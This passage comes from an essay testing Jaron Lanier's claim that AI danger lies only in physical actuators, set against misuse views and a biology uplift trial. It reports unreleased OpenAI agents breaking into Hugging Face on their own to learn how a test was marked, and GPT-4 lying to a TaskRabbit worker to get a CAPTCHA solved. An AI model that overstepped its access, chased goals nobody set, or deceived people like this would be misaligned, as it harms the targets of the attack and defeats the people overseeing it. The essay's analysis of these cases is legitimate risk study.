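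The harm was real but limited. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that a similar breach of a bank or a hospital could have been worse. She also reports that OpenAI did not know what its agents had done until about a week afterwards.

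Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, five days before OpenAI said publicly that the agents were its own. Until then, the public account was a little like Lanier's thought experiment, because the damage was known but not whose agents had caused it. Much of the first response didn't depend on knowing that. Hugging Face closed the weakness, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the stolen credentials, as it would have done after an attack by a criminal gang.

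In other respects, it mattered a great deal who was behind the attack. Hugging Face's log contained more than 17,000 events, and the company said that such automation makes a broad, patient campaign easier to run. A gang with the same access would probably have looked for something to sell, whereas these agents searched for information on how a test was marked. Only OpenAI could deactivate the unreleased model involved, and it did. A defender who ignored the controller would have repaired the servers but left the source of the attack running.

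The break-in also bears on Lanier's forecast that no AI was good enough to run his swarm. That forecast held for about a decade. METR describes one agent giving others hundreds of assignments over several days, in pursuit of a goal that no person had set. Those agents worked on computer networks, however, and Bondar found that drone swarms in Ukraine had not got beyond small experiments. Nobody has shown an AI taking over printers and sending out killer drones. But it is no longer safe to assume that software cannot organise a long attack by itself, so Lanier's argument now rests only on his causal claim.

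### Hired hands and laboratory robots

Rodney Brooks had listed dexterous hands among the things a malevolent AI would need, but an AI can sometimes use people or equipment instead. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 describes a test in which the model got a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model falsely replied that it had a vision impairment. That year, the chemist Gabe Gomes and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University connected GPT-4 to laboratory equipment, and their system planned and carried out some well-known chemical reactions.

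In both cases people set up the experiment and gave the model its access, so neither is an example of an AI acquiring a body against anyone's wishes. The reactions were harmless and the puzzle was trivial. But both show that a program can get something done in the physical world without owning or building an actuator, by sending a request to a person or machine already there.

### Could a network count as an actuator?

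Lanier could reply that networks, credentials and paid helpers are actuators too, and Poole and Mackworth's broader textbook definition would include them. Hugging Face's servers would then be the interface through which the agents did harm, and securing them would be the right remedy no matter who attacked.

The reply preserves the claim that every harm needs an actuator, but mostly by making it true by definition. If an actuator is anything through which a decision takes effect, no harm could happen without one, and the claim no longer identifies a particular danger. The broad definition also weakens Lanier's forecast. He said in 2014 that harmful actuators were about to arrive, but networks and people for hire were already common, and software has since become better at using them.

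The wider definition also makes regulation harder. A government can try to restrict killer drones because they have few innocent uses, but it can't restrict email, cloud computing and casual labour in the same way. A controller that loses access to one of these can often switch to another.

Lanier might do better to keep his original definition and say that he was talking only about physical harm. That would exclude the Hugging Face break-in, which injured nobody. But he would have to give up the larger claim that preventing AI has "nothing to do with the actual problem that we fear", because people also fear attacks on banks and power grids, which can begin with only a network connection. Even then, the TaskRabbit worker would be a difficulty, because he counts as an actuator under either definition and he acted because of what the program told him.

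## How the argument compares with misuse-focused views of AI risk

The teenagers in Lanier's first scenario need not use AI at all. He leaves out a scenario in which an AI helps them, perhaps by improving the drone's design, getting the printers working or steering the swarm. The teenagers would still decide to kill, so this is misuse risk, the risk that people deliberately use AI to do harm. Lanier's second scenario, in which nobody gives the order, is closer to misalignment risk, the risk that an AI does harm by pursuing goals its makers did not intend.

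People who worry mainly about misuse agree with Lanier that the danger starts with human beings, but disagree about what the AI contributes. They focus on uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with an AI's help than with other available means, such as a search engine. If 10 people in 1,000 could build some weapon with the ordinary internet, and 30 in 1,000 could build it with a chatbot as well, the uplift is threefold. Lanier called the AI component "of little importance", which, applied to the teenagers and their assistant, implies that uplift is close to one.

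### What puts the harm within reach

Fourteen years before Lanier's talk, Joy (2000) worried in *Why the future doesn't need us* about what small groups could do. Nuclear weapons had at first required rare materials and secret information. Joy thought that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would need neither rare materials nor large facilities: "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them." He also feared that their products would copy themselves, so that "one bot can become many", whereas a bomb explodes only once. Lanier's drones also multiply, but only while somebody or something keeps printing them.

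Joy and Lanier disagree about whether would-be attackers lack a device, like Lanier's teenagers, or know-how, like Joy's "extreme individuals." If Joy is right, a program that explains things to anyone who asks is dangerous in itself, and AI matters much more than Lanier allowed. Joy wrote long before chatbots could do this, and his fears about computers were about robots.

In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) described in more detail how AI could help attackers. The 26 authors included Paul Scharre, the critic of "Slaughterbots", and Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic. They call an AI system efficient if, once trained, it does a task faster or more cheaply than a person, and scalable if more computing power or more copies let it do the task many more times. More people are able to carry out an attack when the system is efficient.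 If it is also scalable, people who could already attack can do so more often, and some targets that were not worth attacking become worthwhile.

Brundage and colleagues' main example is spear phishing, sending a fraudulent message tailored to one victim. Attackers used to have to choose between sending a few well-researched messages and many crude ones. If software does the research, they can send many well-researched ones. Brundage and colleagues also expected AI to make some people more willing to attack, because someone who kills with an autonomous weapon doesn't have to be present or look at the victim.

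They partly agreed with Lanier about drones. They wrote that the threat of attacks with flying robots "exists independently of AI", but that AI can magnify it by letting one person do much more damage. They added that no team of people could realistically choose the flight path of every drone in a swarm. So AI helps most with the weapon Lanier used to argue that AI hardly matters. Only drones that kill at random, as his do, could work without coordinated flight paths.

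### What it would cost to prevent it

Lanier never described the new structure of society he asked for. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) describes what such a structure might involve. Bostrom imagines that in 1933 Leo Szilard discovers an easy way to make a nuclear bomb out of a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Szilard can't persuade other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why, which spreads the secret. The government could close the physics departments, but some of the expelled students would guess the reason. In Bostrom's optimistic version, after a few cities are destroyed, the authorities might confiscate glass and batteries, pay informants, raid homes and execute offenders on the spot. In the pessimistic version, societies break up into factions that fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

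Bostrom hypothesizes that at some level of technology the devastation of civilization becomes extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably solve global problems together or stop individuals and small groups from acting. People's motives also vary so widely that a few would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom doesn't claim that the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. A general defence against dangerous inventions would need "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance", in some cases before anyone had invented them.

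Bostrom also wrote *Superintelligence*, the book that had alarmed Musk, yet the easy-nukes story contains no AI. It closely resembles Lanier's story, but with a much bigger weapon. Bostrom sets the threshold for devastation at the death of 15% of the world's population, now about 1.2 billion people, or an equally bad event. If each drone kills at most one person and 20% of flights succeed, as in the worked example above, killing that many would take at least 6 billion flights. Lanier's drones would be horrible, but they would fall far short of the catastrophe that Bostrom thinks might justify watching everybody. That remedy is itself dangerous, because a government that can watch everyone can also crush its opponents, and Lanier, who complained in the same talk about a "surveillance economy", would presumably dislike it.

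Joy rejected defensive shields. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed a kind of immune system made of tiny machines, and Joy objected that it might attack the living world it was supposed to protect. He wanted people to give up the most dangerous technologies and the pursuit of certain knowledge. His precedent was the United States' unilateral decision to abandon biological weapons. He admitted that checking whether commercial laboratories had complied would take inspections on an unprecedented scale, which would reduce privacy and freedom of action.

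Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, favour a much less drastic approach they call resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it, whatever its source. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), they argued that defences against misuse belong mainly downstream of the model. They return to the subject in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They argue that trying to keep powerful AI out of the wrong hands is brittle because it relies on a single barrier. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but AI has no such bottleneck, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best closed ones.

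Kapoor and Narayanan take their precedent from computer security. For years, automated tools have found software flaws on a scale no person could match, and anybody could download them. Defenders used them too, and software became safer. They admit that earlier changes of this kind were painful, and that for a while 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. They also admit that resilience needs legislators, agencies and companies to work together, which the US government does badly. The journalist Derek Thompson, whom they were answering, thinks AI's unforeseen abilities justify extraordinary restrictions on what companies may release.

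This is very close to Lanier's policy, but for a different reason. Lanier thought AI would add little to the danger. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that AI can help attackers, but doubt that anyone can withhold that help for long. More capable AI therefore weakens Lanier's reason for working on actuators, but not theirs.

### How much AI helped 153 novices

People worry most about uplift in biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial designed to measure the uplift from large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots. The 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. They attempted five tasks that together model the steps for making a virus from its known genetic sequence. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

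Each participant worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory. The organisers told them what to achieve but not how, and they had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Seventy-six participants, chosen at random, could use the internet but not AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who judged the results did not know which participants had access to AI.

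The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

| Result | With LLMs | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Succeeded at growing cells, among those who attended at least 35 sessions | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 1.28 |

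Only the last of these differences was statistically significant, but the LLM group got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis added afterwards, Hong and colleagues pooled results from all the tasks and estimated an uplift of 1.32 for the core sequence, with a 95% range from 0.69 to 2.35. The models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and reagents. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because sterile technique is easier to copy from a video than from text.

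This could lend Lanier's argument some support, since the best AI of mid-2025, with its safety classifiers off, made no clear difference to whether novices finished. But the trial also complicates his argument, because about 94% of the participants failed even though they had the equipment and materials. Anybody can launch a drone that has the skill built in, whereas laboratory work still depends heavily on the person's skill. If AI ever supplies that skill, the AI helping the controller will matter a great deal even though the actuator has not changed.

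The trial was also too small to rule out a substantial effect. Its designers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the LLM group to finish, but so few did that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The researchers supplied the laboratory, so the trial didn't test whether AI helps people obtain one, and participants did separate tasks instead of one continuous project. The models tested are now well over a year old, and newer ones are much stronger. Hong and colleagues warned against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

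### Safeguards in the model or checks on DNA orders

A company can train its model to refuse dangerous requests or add a classifier that blocks them. Firms that make DNA to order can also check each order before shipping it. This screening is an actuator-level control, which means a safeguard on the harmful device, its materials or its targets instead of on the AI. It works the same way whether somebody learned from a chatbot or a textbook. Kapoor and Narayanan make this point about screening and similar measures in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, where they also call for tracking access to dangerous materials. But they describe the US government's record on resilience as underwhelming.

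The trial's figures allow a rough comparison of the two. Suppose 1,000 novices with bad intentions attempt something as hard as the core tasks. About 66 would succeed with the internet alone, and about 87 would succeed with an LLM, at an uplift of 1.32. A perfect safeguard in every model would bring the number back to 66, preventing 21 successes. Screening that stopped only half of the 87 would prevent about 44, because it would also stop people who never needed the AI.

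More generally, let *b* be the number who would succeed without AI, *u* the uplift and *s* the share that screening stops. A perfect model safeguard prevents *b*(*u* − 1) successes, and screening prevents *sbu*. The safeguard prevents more when

*u* > 1 / (1 − *s*).

If screening stops half, the safeguard prevents more successes only when uplift is more than twofold. The trial's range of 0.69 to 2.35 includes values above and below two. At a threefold uplift, 198 people would succeed without either measure. The safeguard alone would prevent 132 of those successes, and screening alone would prevent 99. Using both would leave 33 successes, whatever the uplift.

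The comparison makes both model safeguards and DNA screening look more effective than they are. No safeguard covers every model, and models that people can download and alter are the hardest to cover. Screening works only if attackers have to order their DNA, and an AI might help them evade it. Bostrom suggested closing part of that gap by having a few closely monitored providers make DNA as a service, so that people could not buy their own synthesis machines. He also proposed background checks for staff in some laboratories and licences for amateur biologists. These measures are much milder than worldwide surveillance, but he thought they would give only partial protection against a limited set of dangers.

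### Where controls on devices run out

Drones already had some controls of this kind when Brundage and colleagues surveyed them in 2018. Many countries required owners to register certain drones, and manufacturers and governments had put no-fly zones into the software of consumer drones to keep them away from places such as airports. These no-fly zones are a good example of what Lanier wanted, although they consist of code, because they stop a drone at the same line whether a teenager or an AI is flying it. But they don't stop a drone built without them, and anyone printing assassination drones would leave them out.

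Brundage and colleagues thought hardware was easier to govern than AI software because fewer companies made it. One manufacturer, DJI, had about 70% of the world market for consumer drones. They thought this advantage might shrink as more companies entered the market. They also compared limits on selling potentially lethal drones with existing limits on guns and the ingredients of illegal drugs, although shops were already too numerous to supervise as easily as manufacturers. Lasers, nets and radar could protect an airport, but few crowded streets would have these defenses.

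They had more confidence in controls on explosives, which developed countries had long restricted with reasonable success. Such controls also don't restrict people who use drones for harmless purposes, such as wedding photography.

Most devices that can do harm also have ordinary uses, and a government can't ban them all. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* describes an invented scenario in which an attacker buys an office-cleaning robot for cash, hides a bomb inside and sends it into a ministry. It joins the ministry's own robots and cleans the corridors until it recognises the finance minister. In the scenario, shops in the Berlin area sell several hundred robots of that make every week. Guards could check robots for explosives at the door, but banning cleaning robots would make no sense.

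Unforeseen devices are a harder problem for Lanier. He meant his argument to cover any harmful device, but each might need its own rule, probably written after somebody had invented the device and perhaps after somebody had used it. A safeguard in a widely used AI could cover devices the AI's makers never thought of, provided that it detected the dangerous request and the attacker had no other model to use. This is a good reason to work on the AI as well, even for someone who thinks controls on devices are usually better.

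### What Lanier has said since

In May 2023, UnHerd interviewed Jaron Lanier about his New Yorker essay "There Is No A.I.", which his website dates to 20 April. Explaining how people might destroy themselves with the new technologies, he said "we could confuse ourselves into extinction with our own code". He preferred to see AI as a social collaboration among the people whose work goes into it. He had refused to sign an open letter calling for a pause in AI development because he thought the letter still mystified the technology.

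The interviewer also asked whether AI might fall into the hands of someone malicious. Lanier could have brought up the drones, but he talked instead about Russia's fake accounts and what China might do with TikTok's data on the morning of an invasion of Taiwan. His remedy was transparency about the people behind the data. In remarks to The Guardian that Futurism quotes, he said that AI can make fake news "faster, cheaper and on greater scales", and that this might be how humanity goes extinct. This claim about uplift is nearly the same as the one Brundage and colleagues had made. Fake news, like killers, existed before AI, but here Lanier thought AI's contribution could be decisive.

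Lanier's complaint about mythology has hardly changed. In April 2026 he told an audience at Brown University that he objected to "all the surrounding stuff" but was "kind of down with" the tool itself, according to the university's *Jaron Lanier says people are thinking about AI all wrong* (2026). He described the surrounding stuff as cultural, psychological, spiritual, economic and political, and did not include physical devices in that list.

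In January 2026 Lanier debated the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who heads SingularityNET and expects AI systems to become autonomous agents that society may choose to recognise as such. Lanier replied that however autonomous an AI is, "some human has to be responsible for what it does", and that society could not function otherwise (Salmon, 2026, *Goertzel & Lanier clash over AI autonomy & control*). Goertzel answered that the old rules would not work for ever, and that autonomy need not undo civilisation if people shaped the next rules wisely.

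Lanier doesn't mention actuators in any of these statements or take back what he said about them in 2014. He seems to have moved on to other dangers without giving the argument up. But his demand for a responsible human fits that argument badly, because in 2014 he thought it made no difference whether teenagers, an AI or a random process had sent the drones. He could say that he was then talking about how many people die, and is now talking about who should answer for it. Even so, a court would have to find out who or what had sent the drones before it could hold anyone responsible.
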